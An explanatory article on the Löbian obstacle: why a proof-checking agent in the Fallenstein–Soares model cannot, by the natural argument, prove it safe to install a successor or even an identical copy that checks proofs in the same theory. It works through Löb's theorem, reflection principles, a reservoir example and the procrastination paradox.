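# How the Löbian Obstacle Reappears When a Proof-Checking Agent Approves Successor Checkers

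## Background: agents that check proofs, and Löb's theorem

A proof-checking agent is a computer program that departs from its default behaviour only when it has a formal proof that doing so is at least as good. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, use such agents to model machines that can rewrite themselves. The program needed to find a good plan may be large, opaque and unreliable, but the agent's builders have to trust only the small program that checks the proofs.

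The Löbian obstacle is that an agent that checks its proofs in some system of axioms cannot justify, by the natural argument, handing control to another agent that checks proofs in the same system, even an exact copy of itself. The name comes from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result by the logician Martin Löb about sentences of the form "if this is provable, then it is so".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle*. An agent "tiles" when it builds an agent similar to itself, which builds another, and so on. The problem, according to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, is how the original agent can trust the later ones to keep to its objective. In a purely logical setting, this trust requires a formal proof that whatever a later agent concludes will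 be true. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), the study of tiling began with agents that had to prove their actions met some criterion, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle to such proofs.

A year after the draft, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) presented a compact version of the agent, split into two parts, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. They were responding to formal models of AI, most of which, including Marcus Hutter's AIXI, put the agent outside its environment, so that nothing in the world can alter its program. AIXI's definition assumes that the agent's future versions will go on maximising expected utility. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had proposed a framework that puts the agent inside the world, where its future versions are part of the environment and it has to work out how they will behave.

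### The Proposer and the Checker

Fallenstein and Soares simplify the problem to a single step. The agent makes one observation o from a finite set and takes one action a from another finite set. An action covers everything the agent decides at that step, such as the command to a robot's arm and the agent's next internal state, including its program. Rewriting its own code is therefore an action like any other, as is leaving the code unchanged.

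A function EU(o, a), with values between 0 and 1, gives the expected utility of taking action a after observation o, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. This function contains essentially the agent's whole model of the world. The agent needs a definition of EU in the language of set theory, but nobody has to be able to compute EU, because a proof can use the definition without calculating any values.

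The fallback is a default policy, an executable program that picks some action for every observation. "Do nothing" is the obvious candidate, being unlikely to destroy the world. The Proposer, which Fallenstein and Soares call the suggester, is the capable part that nobody fully trusts. Given o, it returns either an error value or an action a together with a formal proof of the sentence

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)).

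They call this sentence the target theorem, a term from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, a closely related design for self-rewriting programs. The proof must be a proof in one fixed formal theory T, for instance ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The Checker (their verifier) tests it. The whole procedure fits in four lines:

```
proposal ← Proposer(o)
if proposal = (a, p) and p is a valid proof in T of "EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))":
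    return a
return fallback(o)
```

The target theorem is weak. The Proposer need not show that a is the best action available, or even that it is strictly better than the fallback, and the Checker never ranks good actions against each other. How much the agent achieves therefore depends on the Proposer. Fallenstein and Soares relate this division of labour to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's wish for a system that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The Proposer is meant to provide the benefit, with the fallback and the Checker there to prevent destruction.

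The Checker can be much simpler than the Proposer because a mechanical procedure can always determine whether a given finite list of formulas is a proof in a formal theory. But if the theory is consistent and contains even a modest amount of arithmetic, no mechanical procedure can determine whether an arbitrary sentence has a proof (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the argument). So the Checker always reaches the correct verdict, while the Proposer has to search as best it can and will sometimes find no proof.

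For example, a program might run a reservoir's pumps, with "leave the pumps as they are" as its fallback, worth 0.50 today. (The figures are illustrative.) The Proposer suggests opening a second valve and attaches a forty-line proof. Each line is an axiom of T or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and the last line is the target theorem. The Checker passes the proof, the valve opens, and the action turns out to be worth 0.62. The proof may not have contained either number; it could have shown, for instance, that opening the valve leaves every outcome at least as good as before.

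Now suppose the Proposer had suggested draining the upper basin instead, with a proof whose seventeenth line divides by a quantity not yet shown to be nonzero. The Checker rejects the proof and the pumps stay as they are, for a value of 0.50. It does so whether the flaw is accidental or deliberate, and whatever draining is worth. The rejection avoids a loss if draining is worth 0.10, but forgoes a gain of 0.40 if draining is worth 0.90, because the Checker rejects a broken proof even when the target theorem is true.

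A real machine would probably not manage reservoirs this way, and Fallenstein and Soares say that reasoning about a physical environment in formal logic is unrealistic. They defend the model because formal logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, which an agent must do when it considers its own future versions, and because a self-improving system that needed very high confidence in some property of its next version would probably use something like it. They also expect many of the difficulties to have counterparts in systems that do not use proofs.

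### The designers' argument, and who needs it

The people who build the agent can argue that it never does worse than its fallback, meaning that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)) for whichever action a it takes. The procedure has two exits. If the agent exits at the last line, it takes the fallback action, so the two sides are equal. If it exits at "return a", the Checker has found a valid proof of the inequality in T. Since T proves the inequality, it is true.

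That "therefore" relies on the designers' belief that T is sound, meaning that everything T proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares state the guarantee with exactly this condition. Coding the Checker carefully does not remove the need for it. If T contained a hidden contradiction, every sentence in its language would have a proof, including the target theorem for draining the basin when draining is worth 0.10. The Checker would then drain the basin even though it was working exactly as designed.

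The running agent, however, does not rely on the general premise that whatever T proves is true. The Proposer submits one proof p at a time, the Checker goes through it line by line, and the valve opens only if p passes. Even if we describe the agent as reasoning in T, it does not need the premise, because the last line of p is the target inequality itself.

The designers cannot proceed like that, because their claim covers every observation and every proof the Proposer might ever produce, most of which they will never see. They need a principle that covers proofs in general. An agent deciding whether to install a successor is in the same position, since the successor's proofs do not exist yet. Whether T can supply this principle depends on what T can prove about its own proofs, which logicians had worked out long before the question came up for machines.

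### Theories, provability and truth

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and rules of inference, such that a machine can recognise the axioms and check that the rules are applied correctly. Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers, is one such theory. ZFC is a far stronger theory in which mathematicians can carry out nearly all of ordinary mathematics. T ⊢ φ means that the theory T proves the sentence φ.

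Sentences and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so one can give each a code number, as Kurt Gödel did in 1931. Facts about proofs then become facts about numbers, which arithmetic can express. In particular, a formula expresses the relation "x is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code y". Putting "there is an x such that" in front of that formula, and the code of φ in place of y, gives the provability statement □φ. □φ is a different statement from φ. In the reservoir example, φ is about water, while □φ is about the existence of a number with certain arithmetical properties.

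A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic this is the same as not proving ⊥, where ⊥ stands for a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of ⊥", therefore expresses the consistency of T in T's own language.

Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. An exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, concerns the theory obtained by adding the axiom "PA proves a contradiction" to PA. If PA is consistent, then so is the enlarged theory, as Gödel's second theorem will show, but the new axiom is false. A proof-checking agent that relied on this theory could choose badly even though the theory is consistent. For example, a bet might pay 1 if a search through all the proofs of PA finds a contradiction, and 0 otherwise. The enlarged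 theory proves that the search succeeds, so the agent can find a valid proof that the bet beats a fallback worth 0.50. It would then take the bet and receive 0.

Expressing soundness inside T is harder than expressing consistency. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no formula in the language of a consistent theory of this kind can serve as a definition of truth for that same language, so no single sentence of T can state "everything T proves is true". Logicians get round this with a schema, the reflection principle:

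□φ → φ, for each sentence φ.

Each instance of this principle covers one sentence. For example, one instance is "if T proves that the pumps are safe, then the pumps are safe." Together the instances cover everything T could prove. The designers' "therefore" was the instance in which φ is the target theorem.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out proving the whole schema. It states that if T is a consistent formal theory containing enough elementary arithmetic (less than PA contains), then T does not prove ¬□⊥. Gödel took a sentence G that T proves equivalent to ¬□G, the statement that G has no proof. By his first incompleteness theorem, a consistent T does not prove G. The proof of this is elementary enough to carry out in T, so T ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, and hence T ⊢ ¬□⊥ → G. If T also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove G, which is impossible if T is consistent.

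When φ is ⊥, the reflection principle becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is logically equivalent to ¬□⊥. A consistent T therefore fails to prove at least this instance of the principle.

The agent would need the reflection principle as a premise in a longer proof about what some other program will do. It would not need the principle as evidence that T is consistent, and T's proof of its own consistency would be worthless as evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything. Gödel's theorem rules out the instances of reflection for ⊥ and for other sentences that T refutes, but it leaves open whether T proves the rest. Those could be enough for the agent, which needs reflection only for the target theorems it cares about.

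### Löb's theorem

The answer came out of what looked like a puzzle. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about sentences that are the reverse of Gödel's, equivalent to their own provability: does T prove them or not? Löb replied in 1955 with a theorem that settles much more than the puzzle. (He credited the general form to an anonymous referee, who, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates, was Henkin.) It reads:

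If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The converse is trivial, because a theory that proves φ also proves "if ψ, then φ" for any ψ. So T proves reflection for exactly the sentences it proves.

Löb's proof uses three facts about □, now known as the derivability conditions.

- **Necessitation:** if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. An actual proof of φ has a code number, and T can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ.
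- **Distribution:** T ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). Given a proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ, writing one after the other and adding χ as a last line gives a proof of χ. T can establish that this always works.
- **Internal necessitation:** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is the reasoning behind necessitation carried out inside T. Verifying it for PA takes about a dozen tedious pages.

Löb also needed the diagonal lemma, which is used to construct Gödel's sentence G. For any formula φ(x) with one free variable, the lemma gives a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ is equivalent to φ applied to the code of ψ.

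Suppose, then, that T ⊢ □φ → φ for some particular φ. The derivation below follows the one in *The Unprovability of Consistency*.

1. T ⊢ S ↔ (□S → φ). The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S that is equivalent, in T, to "if S has a proof, then φ".
2. T ⊢ S → (□S → φ). This is one direction of line 1.
3. T ⊢ □(S → (□S → φ)). Line 2 is a theorem, so by necessitation T proves that line 2 has a proof.
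4. T ⊢ □S → □(□S → φ). By distribution, a proof of S joined to the proof of line 2 yields a proof of □S → φ.
5. T ⊢ □S → (□□S → □φ). Distribution again: if, in addition, □S has a proof, then φ has one.
6. T ⊢ □S → □□S. Internal necessitation: if S has a proof, then □S has one too, so the extra condition in line 5 comes for free.
7. T ⊢ □S → □φ. Lines 5 and 6 combine. Any proof of S would give rise to a proof of φ.
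8. T ⊢ □φ → φ. This is the supposition, reflection for φ, and it enters here for the first time.
9. T ⊢ □S → φ. Lines 7 and 8 chain together: if S has a proof, then φ.
10. T ⊢ S. Line 9 is the very conditional to which S is equivalent by line 1, so T proves S.
11. T ⊢ □S. Necessitation, applied to line 10.
12. T ⊢ φ. Line 11 supplies the condition in line 9, and φ follows.

The argument has the same structure as Curry's paradox, which appears to prove anything from a sentence such as "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If we assume the sentence is true, it follows that Santa Claus exists. This establishes the conditional, which is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. Formal theories avoid the paradox because they cannot define truth for their own language. They can define provability, which does not recreate the paradox in the lines up to 7.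 Line 8 makes □ behave enough like truth, for the single sentence φ, that the same reasoning works again, but this time it gives a valid proof.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If T proved ¬□⊥, it would also prove □⊥ → ⊥, so by Löb's theorem it would prove ⊥.

The result depends on the derivability conditions, and some unusual definitions of provability escape it. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser defined a version that counts a proof of φ only if no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code number. For a consistent theory T, exactly the same sentences are provable under this definition as under the ordinary one, but T can prove the "consistency" statement built from Rosser's definition. The ordinary definition, on which φ is provable when a proof of it exists, satisfies all three conditions and describes what the Checker does.

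If T is sound and proves □φ, then □φ is true, so a proof of φ exists and T proves φ as well. But T cannot in general prove the conditional □φ → φ, which would allow it to conclude φ from the assumption that a proof exists, without first finding a proof or establishing that there is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* makes a related point about PA: all its theorems are true of the natural numbers, yet PA proves the formal version of that fact for a given sentence only if it already proves the sentence.

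In the reservoir example, suppose that draining the basin is worth 0.10 and that T proves this. Let ψ be the target theorem that would permit draining. T then refutes ψ, but if T is consistent, it cannot prove ¬□ψ, which says that ψ has no proof and hence that nothing the Proposer could submit would get the Checker to permit draining. If T proved ¬□ψ, it would also prove □ψ → ψ, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove ψ, which it refutes. Designers who believe that ZFC is sound can be sure that a Checker using ZFC will never let the basin drain, but if they are right about ZFC, this cannot be proved in ZFC.

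## The proof needed to approve a successor, and the step that fails

Replacing the reservoir program with a new version is an action like opening a valve, so the Checker allows it only with a proof of the target theorem. This is difficult because the value of the action depends on what another program will decide later. Fallenstein and Soares write the proof a Proposer would naturally submit as seven numbered statements, most of which cause no problem.

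### What the successor is worth

The parent, the agent now deciding, has made an observation o and is considering an action a that puts a successor in charge. At the next step the successor will make an observation o′ and take the action successor(o′). The next step may not have this form, however, if the boundary between the agent and its environment breaks down. A flood might short the computer's circuits, for instance, or an intruder might alter the program while it runs. Fallenstein and Soares mark this case with an asterisk.

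Let P′(o′) be the probability that the successor observes o′, and P′(∗) the probability of a breakdown. EU′ plays the role for the next step that EU plays for this one, and EU′(∗) is the expected utility after a breakdown. The parent first has to prove in T that

(1) EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′(∗) + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, successor(o′)),

where the sum runs over every observation the successor might make. This is an average over everything that could happen next. To prove it, the parent needs to know what action a does to the machine, for example that it installs this program and not a corrupted copy. It does not need to know whether the successor's decisions will be any good.

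The parent cannot fill in those decisions, because it does not know what they will be. But the successor has a fallback of its own, fallback′, which is a simple program, and the parent can work out what would happen if the successor always took the fallback action. Suppose the next observation is either "water high" or "water low". (The figures are again illustrative.)

| What happens next | Probability | Value if the successor takes its fallback action |
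|---|---|---|
| The agent model breaks down | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Water high | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Water low | 0.6 | 0.53 |

If the model does not break down, the new fallback is worth 0.52 on average. The total is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.04 + 0.468 = 0.508. The parent's own fallback, which is to leave the pumps as they are for good, is worth 0.50. So the new fallback is good enough, and in general this condition reads

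(2) P′(∗) · EU′(∗) + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, fallback′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)).

The left side of this inequality is counterfactual. The successor will not always take its fallback action, and nobody would bother to install it if it did. What the parent needs now is a guarantee that whenever the successor departs from its fallback, it does at least as well:

(3) for every o′, EU′(o′, successor(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, fallback′(o′)).

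Given this guarantee, the rest of the proof is arithmetic. Replacing the fallback actions with the successor's actual ones cannot lower any term of the sum, so installing the successor is worth at least 0.508. This exceeds 0.50, which proves the target theorem.

The parent does not have to foresee any clever action the successor might take, because proving the lower bound of 0.508 is enough. The successor might see low water and find a pumping schedule worth 0.65, in which case installing the successor would actually be worth 0.04 + 0.15 + 0.39 = 0.58.

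Without the guarantee, the lower bound no longer holds. If the successor's Checker passed a plan to drain the basin at low water, worth 0.10, installing the successor would be worth 0.25. Even a mildly bad low-water action, worth 0.51, would bring the total down to 0.496, which is too low for approval. Approval therefore depends on whether T can prove that the successor never does worse than its own fallback.

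### Deriving the guarantee inside T

The designers argued for this property when they built the parent, based on the program's two exits and the soundness of its theory. Fallenstein and Soares want the parent to be able to justify a successor of the same design with the same argument, written as a formal proof in T.

Let T′ be the theory in which the successor's Checker tests proofs, and let □′φ be the sentence "there is a proof of φ in T′". Let φ(o′, a′) stand for the inequality EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, fallback′(o′)), which is the target theorem the successor's Proposer would have to prove before the successor could take action a′. The derivation starts from an assumption about the two theories:

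(4) T ⊢ for every number n, □′φ(n) → φ(n), and likewise for every other formula with a number in it.

This is the reflection principle for T′, with T as the theory that proves it. Observations and actions come from finite sets, so one can number them, and the assumption then covers the successor's target theorems:

(5) T ⊢ for every o′ and every a′, □′φ(o′, a′) → φ(o′, a′).

The parent needs this for every action, including the terrible ones, because it does not know which action the successor will propose.

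The next statement comes from reading the successor's source code. The program has two exits, and on one of them the Checker has just accepted a proof:

(6) T ⊢ for every o′, either □′φ(o′, successor(o′)) or successor(o′) = fallback′(o′).

If the successor's target theorem has a proof, statement (5) turns "has a proof" into "is true". If the successor takes its fallback action, the two sides of the inequality are the same number. Either way,

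(7) T ⊢ for every o′, EU′(o′, successor(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, fallback′(o′)),

which is the guarantee the parent was missing.

The statements about values and fallbacks depend on the environment and hold in a favourable one, while the statement about the source code depends on the program. Only the reflection principle in (4) concerns the relation between T and T′, and it fails when the two are the same. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017), a set of slides on an attempt to build such an agent, gives a shorter version of the argument that fails at the same step. The parent must prove that the successor's actions will be safe, and the successor takes only actions it has proved safe, but going from "proved safe" to "safe" requires a principle that conflicts with the theorems of Gödel and Löb.

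### Correct code and true theorems

"The successor's checker is sound" can mean two different things, and the word tends to hide the difference. It can mean that the code is correct:

*If the Checker accepts p as a proof of φ, then p is a proof of φ in T′.*

Or it can mean that the logic is:

*If there is a proof of φ in T′, then φ.*

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar consider an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. They write that verifying such a system requires knowing that its proof checker admits only valid proofs and, separately, having a reflection principle for the checker's logic, so that the conclusions of valid proofs are true.

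T can prove the claim about the code, that a Checker works as intended, by ordinary program verification, as it would for a sorting routine. It can do so even if T′ is T, because the conclusion is only that a certain string has a certain form, which does not yet imply anything about water. In the derivation above, this claim is part of statement (6), which T proves without difficulty.

Löb's theorem applies only to the claim about the logic. As the previous section showed, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only for those φ that it already proves. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026), which gives computer-checked proofs of these results, states Löb's theorem for any provability predicate that satisfies the derivability conditions. Those conditions don't depend on the Checker's code, so rewriting it in a safer language or halving its length doesn't change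 them.

The two claims are easy to confuse because designers usually assume the second one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies automatic gates that decide whether an AI agent's proposed update to itself should go ahead. One design accepts an update only if it comes with a proof of improvement "checked by a fixed sound proof system". The paper calls this gate sound by construction, which is correct if the proof system is assumed to be sound. People outside the system can make that assumption, but a parent has to prove it as a step of the target theorem, in the only theory its own Checker accepts.

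### From one proof to every proof

Given a specific proof, T can prove that its conclusion holds. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, states that for any particular number m and formula φ, Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if m is the code of a proof of φ, then φ". He calls this explicit reflection and notes that Gödel had observed it by 1938. If m does code a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and the conditional follows. If it does not, PA can prove this by calculation, and the conditional follows because its "if" part is false.

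PA cannot in general prove "if *some* number is the code of a proof of φ, then φ". For each particular number m, PA can prove "if m is the code of a proof of φ, then φ", either by using the proof that m codes or by calculating that m does not code one. But these separate arguments do not combine into a single proof covering every m. A commenter in *AI reflection problem*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, applied this to self-modification. The original AI can confirm that any particular proof the modified AI might produce is valid, but to justify the modification beforehand, it would have to show this for every possible proof.

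The obstacle remains even though the sets of observations and actions are finite. With two observations and five actions, for example, the parent needs only ten instances of reflection, but each instance covers all possible proofs of its inequality, and there are infinitely many candidates.

Proving that every case is provable does not let the parent conclude that every case holds either, as Weaver (2013) shows in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. Let S be any consistent formal theory that includes PA, and let A(g) be the sentence "g is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can prove "for every number g, A(g) has a proof in S" by considering two cases. If g does not code a proof of 0 = 1, a calculation shows this, and that calculation is a proof of A(g). If g does code such a proof, then S is inconsistent and proves everything, including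 A(g). But S cannot prove "for every g, A(g)", because that would prove its own consistency.

In the simple model, the parent can approve a successor that uses the same theory by checking each case. If the successor's Proposer always halts, the parent can run it on "water high" and on "water low". Where the Proposer returns a valid proof in T, the parent copies that proof into its own. Where it returns nothing usable, the parent notes that the successor takes its fallback action. Once both observations are covered, T proves the guarantee in (3) without any reflection principle. Löb's theorem therefore rules out the general argument, but not every proof of the guarantee. The case-by-case proof doesn't help, though, because the parent has to do all of the successor's reasoning in advance.

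The parent might be able to run the successor on every possible observation if there were only two. But if the observation is a picture of ten by ten pixels, each black or white, there are 2^100 possibilities, or about 10^30. The parent would also need to be capable of running the successor at all. *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that if an agent could predict in detail what its smarter successors will do, it would already be as smart as they are. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle and argue that a useful model of self-improvement has to respect it. The parent wants a successor because the successor will find proofs that the parent has not found.

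People do reason about machines whose outputs they cannot predict. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could not predict its moves. *Vingean reflection*, an Alignment Forum article, explains that one can still study how the machine searches through possible games and form a well-founded belief that it will play to win. For the formal setting, the article's rule is to talk about a successor's actions only inside quantifiers, in statements that begin "for every". The guarantee in (3) and the reading of the source code in (6) both have this form. But a statement about every action the successor might prove acceptable also covers every proof it might find, and the parent needs reflection to get from those proofs to the truth of their conclusions.

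A real Proposer has a finite memory, so the successor's Checker could refuse any proof over some length limit. T proves reflection for all proofs up to a fixed length, at least by listing every string up to that length and dealing with each one. For a limit of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, the list has more than 10^301 entries. *Working through a small tiling result*, a post about a related toy agent, traces the failure to the same mismatch, in which a proof of some fixed length would have to certify future proofs of any length. The post presents this as a current theory and marks one step of it as needing a citation.

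The parent could also postpone the question by checking each of the successor's proofs as it arrives. The old Checker would then stay in charge forever, and the successor would have no checker of its own.

### When parent and successor share a theory

Suppose that T′ = T and that the derivation succeeds. Then T proves, for every observation and action, that if T proves the successor's target theorem for that pair, the theorem is true.

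For the pair "water low" and "drain the basin", the inequality φ(low, drain) means that draining is at least as good as the new fallback, which here is the false claim that 0.10 ≥ 0.53. By assumption, T proves □φ(low, drain) → φ(low, drain), which means that the inequality holds if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves φ(low, drain). This follows from the assumption alone, even if nobody submits a proof of the inequality and the successor's Proposer never suggests draining.

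The same reasoning applies to every other pair, so T would prove that every action, after every observation, is at least as good as what the new fallback would do. The new fallback would then be what Fallenstein and Soares call "the worst of all possible policies".

If T can also prove that draining is worth 0.10 and the fallback 0.53, then T is inconsistent, and a Checker that uses T will pass anything. If it can't, T may still be consistent, but it has proved something almost certainly false, because designers choose a fallback like "do nothing" expecting many actions to be worse. In the rare case where the fallback really is the worst policy and T can prove this, the guarantee in (3) follows immediately, and the parent doesn't need the reflection principle.

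Fallenstein and Soares point out that the diagonal lemma lets one construct a theory that extends ZFC and includes its own reflection principle among its axioms. By Gödel's second theorem, this theory is inconsistent. With ordinary ZFC in both places, which mathematicians generally take to be consistent, the reflection principle is not available. The derivation therefore stops at (4), and the Proposer has no valid proof to submit. The parent takes its fallback action, worth 0.50, and forgoes a successor worth at least 0.508. People who believe that ZFC is sound can see that this is a mistake.

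The derivation does work if T can prove reflection for a weaker theory T′, so a parent can use it to approve successors that reason in weaker theories than its own, but not successors that reason in equally strong ones.

### Even an identical copy

The derivation did not depend on the successor being new or clever. Suppose the reservoir's owners buy a second computer, and the Proposer suggests copying the program there byte for byte, with the same Proposer, Checker and fallback. The new machine is slightly more reliable, which accounts for the gain from 0.50 to 0.508. The parent still has to prove that the copy will never do worse than its fallback. Because the copy's Checker uses T, the parent again needs T's reflection principle, and the natural proof fails at the same place.

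Fallenstein and Soares treat inaction as a special case of rewriting, in which the agent rewrites itself into an identical agent. On this view, even an agent that stays as it is must trust a successor. They apply this to Schmidhuber's Gödel machines and conclude that a Gödel machine runs into the Löbian obstacle when it tries to rewrite itself into another that checks proofs in the same theory.

In Weaver's version of the problem, nothing is installed. A machine M may perform a certain action once it has established a sentence A. To save time, it builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory S and asks it to look for a proof of A. The assistant reports that it has found one. M knows exactly how the assistant works and has no doubt that the report is correct. M therefore learns that A is provable in S, but it cannot infer A from this. Weaver observes that nothing the assistant could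 tell M would help, except a line-by-line account of the proof. M has to fetch the proof and check all of it, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

*A simple model of the Löbstacle*, an Alignment Forum post, uses a toy case to show what the parent cannot rule out. A series of agents, all using PA, face the same choice in turn. Each can quit, continue and leave the outcome to the next agent, or explode, which is bad for every agent before it. Each agent works through a fixed list of proof searches and acts on the first that succeeds. Suppose the next agent's list begins with a search for a proof in favour of exploding. That search will fail because no such proof exists. But it would succeed if PA were inconsistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. The current agent therefore cannot prove that the next one will not explode, so it quits.

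The same post describes a chain of agents with a shared theory in which trust succeeds. If every later agent's list begins with a search for a proof in favour of continuing, then they all continue, and PA can prove it. A proof that the agents continue would cause them to continue, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. But putting almost any other action ahead of "continue" brings the failure back, and the post's author does not consider the arrangement a robust basis for trust.

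The refusal of a copy is a different problem from the general incompleteness of proof-based methods, all of which miss something. Moser and colleagues prove that, for a score that gives a program 1 if it halts with output 1 on a certain input and 0 otherwise, any gate that relies on a fixed proof system misses infinitely many real improvements. Such a gate can miss an improvement because no proof of it exists. But for the copy, the designers have a convincing argument a few lines long, and they relied on it when they switched the parent on. Fallenstein and Soares complain that the parent cannot repeat this argument.

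### Why a small checker is not enough

The point of splitting the agent in two was to keep the trusted part small. The successor's Checker may be only a few hundred lines long, and anyone can read it, so it can seem like the easiest part of the successor to approve, and the concern about approving it can seem unnecessary.

A Checker's code is short, but you can infer very little from its length about the theory it checks. Take the theory from the previous section that adds the false axiom "PA proves a contradiction" to PA. Its Checker is the Checker for PA with one more entry in the list of axioms. It is about as short, and one can verify just as thoroughly that it accepts all and only the valid proofs of its theory. But it would also approve the losing bet on finding a contradiction in PA. A parent that had confirmed only that the code was correct would have no grounds for preferring one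 of these Checkers to the other.

A better version of the objection is that the parent should reason about what the successor does rather than about its proofs. Engineers routinely verify programs without meeting the obstacle from Löb's theorem, because they prove facts about the program's behavior. If the successor can only choose between two valve settings, and the parent has already shown that both are at least as good as the new fallback, then the guarantee in (3) follows directly, regardless of which theory the successor uses or whether it uses one.

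This works, and a sensible Proposer would use it whenever it could, but it requires the parent to have examined every action open to the successor. A successor with its own Checker may take any action for which it finds a proof, including actions nobody has thought of yet. For those actions, the parent knows in advance only that there will be a proof.

The remaining objection is that the parent's behaviour shows it already trusts T. The LessWrong post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent must believe its own logic is sound to act on any of its conclusions. This belief is metalogical, meaning that it is about the logic and is not derived within it. According to the post, the obstacle disappears once the agent extends the same belief to other agents' proofs.

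The agent does not need the belief that whatever T proves is true when it already has a proof, because explicit reflection covers that case. The belief would be enough to handle proofs that do not exist yet, but the agent cannot use it, because its Checker accepts only proofs in T and the belief is not a theorem of T. The designers could add the belief to T as an axiom, but the resulting stronger theory could not prove its own reflection principle either. Alternatively, they could change the rule for when the Checker may allow an action.

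## Two further failures: endless postponement and an untrustworthy fallback

The most direct repair is to choose a theory T that has its own reflection principle among its axioms. Parent and successor can then share T, and the approval proof always succeeds. But such a theory is inconsistent, and the Proposer could do harm if it found the contradiction. Fallenstein and Soares describe a case in which the harm comes from a sensible-looking argument that an ordinary proof search could easily find.

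### The procrastination paradox

Suppose the agent's only goal is to press a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same, and it faces the same choice at the next step.

The agent reasons that at the next step the same program will either press the button or wait again, and that it will wait only if it has a proof that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way and that waiting now does no harm, so it waits. But every later step is exactly like this one, so the agent keeps waiting and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

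The formal version is short. There is only one possible observation, so we can leave it out of the notation. The fallback is to press, and EU(press) = 1. Waiting is worth whatever the next self achieves, so EU(wait) = EU(next), where "next" stands for the action the program takes at the next step. Before it can wait, the agent needs a proof in T of the target theorem EU(wait) ≥ EU(press). The Proposer can submit this one, which follows the approval proof:

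1. Either □(EU(next) ≥ EU(press)), or next = press, from the program's source code.
2. □(EU(next) ≥ EU(press)) → EU(next) ≥ EU(press), by the reflection principle, now an axiom of T.
3. EU(next) ≥ EU(press), from lines 1 and 2.
4. EU(wait) ≥ EU(press), because EU(wait) = EU(next).

The proof is valid in T, so the Checker passes it and the agent waits. At the next step, the deterministic Proposer submits the same proof again.

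The equation EU(wait) = EU(next) does not determine the value of waiting. If the program always waits, the equation becomes EU(wait) = EU(wait), which holds for any value. We can match the story by adding that waiting is worth 1 if some later self presses the button and 0 if none does, but this makes T inconsistent. T can prove that the program waits by working through its computation. Since every step is the same, T can also prove that no later self presses the button. So T proves EU(wait) = 0, while line 4 gives EU(wait) ≥ 1.

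A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, an Alignment Forum post, compares the argument to a recursion with no base case. Each step passes the job on to the next, but nothing shows that any agent ever does it. According to the commenter, the job can be postponed forever only if the line of successors has no end. In a finite universe, or if the first agent builds in something like a countdown, some agent eventually presses the button.

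### ZFC and the two-sided test

With ordinary ZFC, line 2 is unavailable. The agent has no proof to submit, so it falls back to pressing the button. A cleverer Proposer could not change this if ZFC is consistent. If the Proposer submitted a valid proof that EU(wait) ≥ 1, the program would wait at every step. ZFC could prove this by working through the computation, and would then also prove that EU(wait) = 0, contradicting the first proof. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox".

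At the reservoir, the same refusal was a mistake, because the parent turned down a copy worth at least 0.508 and kept a fallback worth 0.50. Removing that refusal while keeping the useful one is hard because the two cases meet the same conditions. In both, the new fallback is at least as good as the old one, and the parent lacks only a guarantee that the next self will never do worse than its fallback. A single approval is also harmless in both. The agent loses nothing by waiting once if its next self presses the button, but it does harm by approving another delay at every step.

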